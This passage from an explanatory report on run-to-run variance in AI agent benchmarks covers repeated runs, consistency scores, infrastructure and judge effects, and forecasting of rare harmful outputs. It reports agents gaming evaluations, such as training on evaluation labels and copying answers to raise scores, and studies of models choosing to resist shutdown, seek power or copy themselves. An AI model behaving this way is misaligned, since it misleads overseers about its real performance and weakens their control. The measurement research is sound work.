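The gap between the best and worst case is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview, which is more than the 24.9 points that Bjarnason and colleagues give as the largest. Their figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which comes from Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. With five attempts, that agent's success rate rises from 35.4% to 60.3%, close to the 63.8% that the same model reaches on a single attempt in nano-agent. This suggests that R2E-Gym, the less suitable scaffold, made Devstral-2 unreliable on many tasks it could still solve.

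Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation to trajectories diverging early. In nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was within the first 1% of the trajectory. For Qwen3-32B, the median was token 9 at the suggested temperature and token 32 at temperature 0. They expect longer tasks to vary more, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow, but they leave testing this to future work. Their results give some reason to doubt it. Two trajectories can differ almost from the start and both fix the bug, and when DeepSWE-preview's trajectories in nano-agent diverged much later at temperature 0, the standard deviation of its score stayed at 1.0.

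Both scaffolds kept the whole conversation in the model's context. Many commercial agents instead summarise older parts of a long conversation to save space, and the summary may differ between runs. The experiment did not measure how much variation this adds.

### Up to 64 runs of each question

Mustahsan and colleagues ran fewer tasks many more times. In October 2025 they ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in the GAIA validation set. They did the same with eight models or model set-ups on a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. They ran o4-mini deep research, a slower agent, only 8 times per question because of its cost.

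On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. Mustahsan and colleagues read a high ICC as a sign of a consistent agent, but we can also use their figures to calculate the chance that two runs on the same question disagree. This chance is twice the within-task variance and appears in the last column of the table.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
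| 1 (easiest) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

GPT-5 has the higher ICC at every level, but its runs agreed clearly more often than GPT-4o's only at the easiest.

The ICC depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks in a benchmark and 10% of the time on the other half. The within-task variance is 0.09 on every task, the between-task variance is 0.16, and the ICC is 0.64. If the evaluator drops the hard half, the remaining tasks all have the same success probability, so the between-task variance and the ICC both fall to zero, even though the agent's behaviour on those tasks hasn't changed.

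Now suppose the evaluator keeps all the tasks, and a better model raises the success rate on the hard half to 90% too. Accuracy goes from 50% to 90%, two runs disagree as often as they did before, and the ICC again falls from 0.64 to 0. Developers would reject this upgrade if they followed the advice of Mustahsan and colleagues, which is to trust a gain in accuracy from replacing one component agent with another only if the ICC also rises.

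Something similar happened on FRAMES, where both models had search. GPT-5 answered 77.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 63.5%, but the ICC was 0.496 for GPT-5 and 0.735 for GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was less stable, and its runs did disagree more often, about 18% of the time against 13% for GPT-4o. But about two thirds of the drop in the ICC came from the between-task variance, which halved as GPT-5 got more of the questions right.

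The recommendation to report within-task variance next to the ICC is right, because the variance is more useful than the ICC for judging whether an agent will do the same thing twice.

Their simpler formula for the standard error, which counts every run as a separate task, does badly with this many runs, because the 64 runs of a question all share its difficulty. For GPT-4o on the easiest level of GAIA, it gives a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points, while the correct one in their results is ±8.7 points. With n questions, T runs of each and an intraclass correlation of ICC, the number of runs on separate questions that would be equally informative is

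$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1 + (T-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

With 53 questions, 64 runs of each and an ICC of 0.561, the 3,392 runs provide about as much information about GPT-4o's accuracy on questions of this kind as 93 runs on 93 different questions would.

### Scores for consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose scores that measure consistency directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on the airline tasks of τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Their protocol is to run each task five times.

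Three kinds of consistency are scored from 0 to 1. Outcome consistency is high when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Trajectory consistency compares the actions in different runs, first by how often each type of action occurs, then by the order of the actions. Resource consistency is high when cost, time and the number of calls vary little between runs.

The formula for outcome consistency has changed. On the methodology page of its online tracker, Princeton, where the researchers work, gives this definition for a task with K runs and an observed success rate of $\hat p$:

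$$C = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \epsilon}$$

Here $s^2$ is the sample variance of the outcomes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction was meant to compare the variance with the largest value it could have at that success rate. But in K runs of a pass/fail task, the success rate determines the sample variance, which always equals $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Whenever the results are mixed, the fraction is therefore almost exactly K/(K − 1), and C is −1/(K − 1). With five runs that is −0.25, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. The tracker replaces negative values with 0. A task with unanimous results has zero variance and scores 1.

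The average score is therefore the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. The tracker's older results fit this exactly. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.538, which is 14 of 26 tasks. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives 0.440, which is 22 of all 50 original tasks.

A score that measures how often all of an agent's runs agree falls as the evaluator adds runs. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task, the chance that all its runs agree is 73% with three runs, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

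Four readers spotted the mistake, and Rabanser and colleagues thank them in the newest version of the paper, which uses a different formula:

$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two.

The new formula still depends on the number of runs, though less strongly. When an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, its consistency should be 0. But in a small number of runs, chance often produces more successes than failures or the reverse, so the expected score is 1/K, where K is the number of runs. That is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Multiplying the estimated variance by K/(K − 1) would remove this error.

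The difference matters because some results on the tracker seem to come from three runs per task. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% on 26 tasks. Three runs per task make 78 runs, and 62 successes out of 78 rounds to 79.5%. Five runs per task make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to that figure. With three runs, every task with mixed results splits two to one and scores 1/9, so the corrected formula again only counts unanimous tasks.

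GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 corresponds to mixed results across runs on 5 of 26 tasks. GPT-5.2's score of 0.795, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, corresponds to 6, so the two models differ by one task. Correcting for the small number of runs would lower the scores to about 0.74 and 0.69.

The increase from the older 0.538 to the newer 0.795 also doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 became more consistent, because the older score comes from a different reasoning setting, the old formula and, judging by its accuracy of 67.7%, five runs per task. The new formula would give those same runs a score between 0.56 and 0.70.

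Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is still low in all the models and that newer models have not reliably improved it. On GAIA, a typical good consistency score is about 0.70, which means two runs of the same task disagree roughly one time in five. That rate is high for a company that wants to use the agent without supervision.

Rabanser and colleagues also find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler possibility is that smaller models fail more consistently, since an agent that fails every task in every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 20.0% accuracy scores 0.72 and one with 71.5% accuracy scores 0.70. The first agent can't be succeeding every time on more than a fifth of the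 tasks, so at least some of its consistency comes from repeated failure. Rabanser and colleagues give the same explanation for models that are more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions. A fairer test of their suggestion would compare a small and a large model on tasks where both have similar success rates.

The paper also finds that agents choose similar types of action in each run but vary the order, a pattern it calls "what but not when". On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.883 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.815 for consistency in their order. Some of this gap reflects differences in length rather than order, because the order score uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose an agent searches and then reads in one run, and does this twice in another. The mix scores 1 because the proportions of each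 action are identical, but the order scores 0.5.

Resource consistency was lowest on GAIA, where agents work on the open web. The agent with 71.5% accuracy scored 0.68 on this measure, so the standard deviation of its resource use was nearly 40% of the average. This variation may matter to a company that pays by the token, even when every run succeeds.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults. Comparing reasoning models with the others therefore partly compares temperatures. The researchers also point out that agents that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy may be less reliable in practice than these results suggest.

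### Memory limits and crashes

Two laboratories that test the same agent may also get different scores because their machines differ. Repeating a test on one set-up can't reveal this effect. Anthropic investigated it after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done in a computer terminal, didn't match the public leaderboard.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as the agent exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. Anthropic's engineers then ran the benchmark under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

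Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts under the strict limit, 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended resources, the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. From there to no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. With more memory, the agent could install large packages and run test suites that it couldn't before. The total rise in the success rate from the strict limit to no limit was 6 points.

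Machines can therefore affect a score in two ways. Occasional crashes make it vary randomly between runs. This variation averages out over many runs, but the average is still lower because crashes make some attempts fail that would have succeeded. A memory limit that rules out certain solutions lowers the score every time, so more runs don't correct for it.

The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, each run ten times, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. That increase is about two standard errors if each setting had its own ten runs and the within-task variances were those that Bjarnason and colleagues' results imply. This is weaker evidence than the Terminal-Bench result, although the score rose with each increase in memory.

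Some of the 6-point difference came from extreme settings. Across the moderate ones, the spread was just under 2 points, which adds to the variation between full runs. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard leads below 3 points unless the developers have documented and matched their set-ups.

### Variation from the judge

Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model, o4-mini, as the judge and expected it to add very little variation, but did not check. *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark of 258 scenarios in which agents use tools and work from images, gives separate figures for grading the same trajectories again and for repeating the full runs. The standard deviation was below 1.3 points in both cases.

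Each repeated full run is graded again, so the variance between full runs includes the judge's variance. If the two standard deviations are nearly equal, the judge could account for most of the variation. The upper limit of 1.3 points is not precise enough to show whether this is the case.

The variation is small partly because the score averages 258 scenarios, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out. But the agents were also fairly consistent. A standard deviation below 1.3 points implies a within-task variance below 0.044, so two runs of the same scenario disagree less than 9% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. One likely reason for this consistency is that 53% of the failures among capable models came from misreading an image in otherwise correct work. A model that misreads a small label once will probably misread it again, though nobody has tested this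 on these scenarios.

The ranking of the models was also stable when two other judges graded the same trajectories. The rank correlations with the original order were between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. This is unsurprising, because success rates ranged from 11.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 48.8% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and an error of 1.3 points would barely change the overall order. It could easily swap models with similar scores, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 0.7 points behind Claude 4.5 Opus, and two other models tied at 41.5%. Because the correlations come from regrading one set of trajectories, they show that the choice of judge hardly affects the ranking, but not how the ranking would change if the agents attempted the tasks again.

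The judge's pass rate is about 10 points too low, a bias much larger than its random variation. Three human experts labelled 100 of the trajectories and passed 44 by majority vote. The judge passed 34 of the same 100. It wrongly failed 12 that the humans had passed and wrongly passed 2 that they had failed.

### Results from older models

Newer models have since surpassed all the models in these studies. Bjarnason and colleagues got their coding results from open models that were well behind the best commercial ones and scored at most about 64%. Mustahsan and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. Rabanser and colleagues have the most recent results, and their newest models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from April and May 2026.

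The exact figures will not carry over to stronger agents, but the success rate limits how much scores can vary. If chance affects each task independently, the score of an agent that solves half of 500 tasks can have a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points between full runs. For an agent that solves 95% of them, the limit is 1.0 point. Strong agents will therefore have steadier scores on an old benchmark, but the differences between their scores will also be smaller. The larger variation can return when developers move to a harder benchmark and success rates fall back towards 50%.

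## Hundreds of runs of one task

A benchmark averages out chance variation over hundreds of tasks, but a company that gives an agent a single job gets only one result. To measure how much that result can vary, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents attempt the same machine-learning task 584 times in September 2026.

### The flight-delay task

The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight facts such as the airline, the route and the departure time. The program uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The agent must rewrite the training code to improve the predictions. It gets 100,000 flights from 2005 to train on and 100,000 from 2006, the evaluation set, to check its progress, and it may run 40 experiments. The researchers then score its final code on a million other flights from 2006 that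 the agent never sees.

Each program gets a graded score rather than a pass or fail. The score is the AUROC of its predictions, which is the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scores 0.7148. The scores are a poor measure of how predictable delays are, because the data include each flight's actual departure time, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. But every agent had the same data, so comparisons between agents are still fair.

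The first of three studies tested six scaffolds on six hosted versions of open models, mostly three times each. The second paired three of those scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models and ran every pairing 52 times with the same prompt, data, computing budget and type of machine. The third ran the same three scaffolds 52 times each on GLM-5.3, a larger relative of one of the two models.

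### How far apart identical runs land

The table gives the results of the second study. The first three columns of figures leave out the ten runs that broke the task's data rules.

| Scaffold and model | Average | Standard deviation | Best run | Rule-breaking runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 | 0 of 52 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 | 5 of 52 |
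| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 | 1 of 52 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 | 0 of 52 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 | 3 of 52 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 | 1 of 52 |

The median standard deviation within a pairing is 0.0107, while the best and worst pairing averages are only 0.0095 apart. Even this comparison overstates the effect of pairing, because it sets a standard deviation against the full range of six averages. The standard deviation of those averages is about 0.0036, and some of that is chance. The choice of pairing explains less than a tenth of the variance in scores, and the rest comes from differences between identical runs.

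The scores differ mainly because the agents wrote different programs. Very little of the spread comes from the scoring. Retraining the same finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, and the limited number of test flights adds a standard error of about 0.0005. Runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, but this may be partly because agents are more likely to continue when their search is going well.

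Suppose a team tries two pairings three times each and adopts the one with the higher average. If the standard deviations of single runs are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}$$

On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi leads OpenCode by 0.0053, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0091. The true lead is therefore 0.58 standard deviations, so if scores are roughly bell-shaped, OpenCode will come out ahead 28% of the time. Pi and Hermes are 0.0015 apart, so the weaker one will come out ahead 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka went through every possible draw of three runs from each pairing on the same model and also found that the weaker pairing won 28 to 44% of the time.

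In the closest cases, it isn't certain which pairing is weaker. The 0.0015 gap between pi and Hermes has a standard error of 0.0023 after about 50 runs of each.

Larger effects are easier to detect. Every rule-abiding run in the second study beat the starting program, by about 0.026 on average. In the third study, GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than GLM-5.3 Flash, a gap of seven standard errors, but if each were run once, the smaller model would still score higher 28% of the time. One run is good evidence that these agents can improve the program, but telling two scaffolds apart would take tens of runs or more.

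### The highest scores

The rules required agents to train only on the 2005 flights. They also banned features computed from the batch of flights being scored, because such features make the prediction for one flight depend on which others are in the batch. Five of the 312 runs added the labelled evaluation set to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. Another five computed features from the batch and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The seven highest scores in the study came from these ten runs. The best score among the other runs was 0.7695.

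None of the ten saw the hidden flights. The runs that trained on the evaluation set had twice as many labelled flights as the rules allowed, and the extra ones came from the same year as the test, so these runs' predictions may really have been better, which makes the violation hard to detect from scores. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied a case that is easier to detect, in which a user kept pressing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to raise their score on a file that included the answers. In all ten of their runs, the score on that file reached 100%, while accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%. A hidden test exposes agents that copy answers, but in the flight study the runs that broke the rules also did best on the hidden test.

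Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore audited the code of every finished program, whatever its score. One automatic trace checked whether the evaluation labels reached a step that trains the model. The other looked for statistics computed on the flights being scored. Claude read the code that the traces flagged and drafted the verdicts, for which the researchers take responsibility. Across the second and third studies, seven flagged programs turned out to be within the rules, though one was borderline. A simpler check, which flags any run whose best evaluation score is more than 0.03 above its hidden-test score, would have flagged two runs that followed the rules and missed two that had trained on the evaluation labels. The traces can also miss violations, because they detect only the kinds they were written to find.

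Including the ten runs raises the mean of the whole study only from 0.7407 to 0.7420, and the gap between the best and worst pairings only from 0.0095 to 0.0098. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka conclude that their central comparisons don't depend on whether the runs are included. That is true of the spread, but the order changes when every run is counted, because Hermes moves ahead of OpenCode on GLM-5.3 Flash and ahead of pi on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. It then has the highest average on both models. Hermes also produced eight of the ten violations.

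Keeping the best of several runs makes the problem worse. Four of the 52 runs of Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash trained on the evaluation labels, and all four outscored every rule-abiding run in the study. A team that drew three of the 52 runs at random, with replacement, would have a 21% chance of including at least one of those four. With ten draws, the chance would be 55%. If the draw included one, keeping the highest-scoring run would mean keeping a program that broke the rules. Choosing by the evaluation score is no safer, because those programs had trained on the evaluation labels.

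The remedy is to reject rule-breaking runs before ranking the others. This discards few runs here, because about 97% of single attempts followed the rules. Keeping the best compliant program out of three raised the median score by 0.0081. Preventing violations is better where possible. A developer can keep the evaluation labels behind a scoring service, so that the agent gets a score but never the answers. Clear instructions also help. When Chen, Lau and colleagues explicitly banned exploiting the labels, the share of runs that exploited them fell from 100% to 8.3%.

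The way evaluators score rule-breaking runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task, measured in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks had no data left.

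### The same programs a year later

All these scores are for flights from 2006, the year the agents used to check their progress. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also retrained the 464 working programs from the second and third studies and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The table covers only runs that followed the rules.

| | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
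| Runs that did worse than the starting program | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Median standard deviation within a pairing | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gap between the best and worst of six pairings | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Median gain from keeping the best of three runs | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |

The second row shows most clearly that the 2006 results failed as a forecast. None of the 446 runs was harmful on the 2006 flights, so the usual calculation puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm at 0.7%. On the 2007 flights, the rate of harm was 7.4%. Scoring more runs on the 2006 flights would only have lowered the bound further.

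The average gain fell by two thirds, while the spread between runs fell by only about half, so the spread rose from about 40% of the gain to about 65%. Relative to the gain, the agents' results had become less predictable, which is why some programs ended up below the starting point.

The differences between pairings nearly disappeared on the 2007 flights. The best and worst of the six averages, each from about 50 runs, were about 0.0021 apart, which is roughly the gap chance alone would produce if all six pairings were equally good. A company that had paid for 312 runs to find the best pairing on 2006 data would have learned almost nothing about which to use a year later. It would also have struggled to pick the best individual programs. Within a pairing, programs ranked almost the same on the evaluation set as on the hidden 2006 flights, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the correlation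 between hidden 2006 scores and 2007 scores was only 0.38.

In the second study, rule-breaking runs took seven of the ten highest scores on the 2007 flights, just as they had on the 2006 flights, so a later test wouldn't have exposed them either. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not test why the honest runs' gains shrank. The agents had up to 40 tries at improving their score on the 2006 flights and may have picked up patterns peculiar to that year.

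### What one task can establish

When every run repeats the same task, differences between tasks can't contribute to the spread, as they can in many-task benchmarks. The flight study is therefore strong evidence that identical runs can produce work of very different quality. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also repeated a single data-analysis task, and the results differed between executions with the same settings. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents working independently often disagreed about whether the data supported a hypothesis. But that experiment varied the model and the wording of the prompt, so its spread is not purely variation between identical runs.

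The size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. We can't estimate how much results vary between tasks from runs of only one, and a pairing that leads on flight delays may trail on another task. The rate of rule-breaking is even less likely to carry over. It was 3% in the second study, but *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026), which covers 48 machine-learning tasks, found rates of up to 47.9% with one scaffold and no cases with another.

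Selecting among attempts also doesn't always favour rule-breaking runs. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose among candidate next steps while the agent worked. Only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts involved cheating. Selection did not increase the rate, probably because the selector judged steps rather than comparing final scores. The danger in the flight study came from choosing by a score that rule-breaking could raise.

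### Steady and erratic failure

The pattern of results matters even with only three runs. In one *SaaS-Bench* task, the agent has to process an expense claim across three business applications and gets partial credit for each correct step. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 in all three runs.

An engineer can compare a good Qwen trajectory with the bad one and look for where they diverge. Doubao has no good run to compare against, so the engineer has to find out what blocks it, perhaps by checking whether it can operate the software at all. A broken task is unlikely to explain Doubao's failures, since Qwen completed most of the task.

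*SaaS-Bench* treats Doubao's scores as a sign of a deterministic failure, but three runs are weak evidence for that. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 on the same task, and an agent that does well in a third of its runs will still do poorly three times in a row about 30% of the time. All six poor runs by these three models scored exactly 0.10, so the agents may have hit the same obstacle early in the task. The trajectories would show whether they did.

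## Forecasting rare behaviour from repeated sampling

A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts before release, after which users send it a billion. If one prompt in a million leads to something harmful, the test will almost certainly miss it, but users will encounter it about a thousand times. Even if the test finds nothing harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or three million of the billion prompts.

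In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each of the same thousand prompts is to produce the behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. They call this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability. It is the per-task probability p with harm in place of success. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.001 looks safe in almost any small test, but it is much more likely to produce the behaviour than a prompt with a probability of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues use prompts with these relatively high probabilities to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts.

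### Extending a line through the worst prompts

They first estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with p and can take any value, so a line drawn through the scores never leads to a probability above 1. Jones and colleagues then keep the ten highest scores and pair each with S, the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. With m test prompts, the i-th highest score gets a fraction of i/(m + 1), a detail that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred from a plot in the original paper. A least-squares fit then gives the line

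$$\log S = a\psi + b$$

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

Researchers expect a line because of extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of the tail is roughly a straight line. The theory also allows two other kinds of tail, and Jones and colleagues have only a loose argument for expecting this one, an analogy with how a model's error falls during training. The line is therefore an assumption that needs checking.

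To forecast the score that one prompt in n will reach, set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

$$-\log n = a\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Jones and colleagues print log n − b where the derivation gives log n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum use the correct sign.

As a made-up example, suppose the 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has one of 0.01. These two points determine a line with a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

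| Prompt | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.046 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

Each tenfold step adds 0.405 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. If p itself had kept rising tenfold, it would have reached 0.1 and then 1. The formula with the wrong sign gives 0.97 for the 1-in-100 prompt, where the test measured 0.001. It doesn't reproduce even the points the line was fitted to, so the error is probably in the printed equation and not in the experiments.

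### Worst prompts, frequencies and totals

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, including worst-prompt risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-prompt risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts that users send. Its forecast is $p_n$, which is 0.13 for 100,000 prompts in the example. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They forecast it by finding where the line crosses that threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 51,000 exceeds 0.1.

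Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one output shows the behaviour when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

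The worst prompts don't necessarily cause most of the harm. In the example, the top 1% of prompts would produce about five harmful outputs in 100,000 uses. Half would come from prompts between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels, which the test already covered. A developer who wants only the expected number of harmful outputs could average the elicitation probabilities in the test and skip most of the extrapolation. Extrapolation matters more when a few prompts are far more dangerous than the rest, or when people can share a prompt that works reliably.

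### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, all meant to draw out an answer. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give one fixed answer, or a key word from it. They made forecasts from small sets of prompts and checked those forecasts against much larger sets.

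They compared the tail method with a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, so it extrapolates mainly from ordinary prompts. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Prompts tested | Forecast range | Tail method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
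| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | Thresholds of 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method was clearly better on all three, but its errors were large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, so even if all of the 72% were off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% would have to be off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives 86% within a factor of ten, but only for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Using more test prompts reduced the average error, from 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

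The tail method underestimated the worst-prompt risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A method with no bias in either direction would underestimate it half the time, so the tail method tends to overestimate, which is the less dangerous error. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this tendency to the fractions that Jones and colleagues assign to the top scores. The highest score in a sample is usually rarer than its assigned fraction implies, so the forecast rises too quickly.

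Averaging the forecasts of behaviour frequency from 1,000 random test sets cut the error from 0.8 to about 0.4. A developer normally has one test set, so the relevant error is 0.8.

Only one of the misuse experiments estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 prompts 100 or 500 times each, and an answer counted if it contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of worst-prompt risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst test prompt. When every test prompt had an elicitation probability below 0.5 but a later prompt exceeded it, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases. The error was small partly because the probabilities were already high, and a probability of 0.3, for example, can rise by only about half an order of magnitude.

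Jones and colleagues also tried using the forecasts to save money on red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. They used the forecasts to predict whether many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would turn up the more dangerous prompt. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

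### Power-seeking and self-preservation

The same method can forecast misaligned choices by a model that nobody is trying to misuse. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 of these prompts, for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. The researchers then gave the model 107 questions with two possible answers. In one, it could accept or resist a temporary shutdown, and in others it could take more power or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it picked the misaligned answer.

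The tail method's forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. But forecasting is most useful when no test prompt has yet pushed the probability above 0.5, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 for the tail method and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the tail method's error was 0.07 and the baseline's was 0.06. The tail method did much better at forecasting how many system prompts would lead the model to give the misaligned answer. It was off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the baseline.

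These tests are weak evidence of how agents behave, because the model only had to choose a letter, whereas an agent that seeks power has to take a series of actions. Jones and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers may not match behaviour in open-ended situations.

### Prompts that the test set lacks

In each of these experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same generator. A developer can get closer to real use by drawing test prompts from past conversations, as *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* does, but people may still use a new model differently.

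Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the open model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Testing only the original wording would not have revealed this risk.

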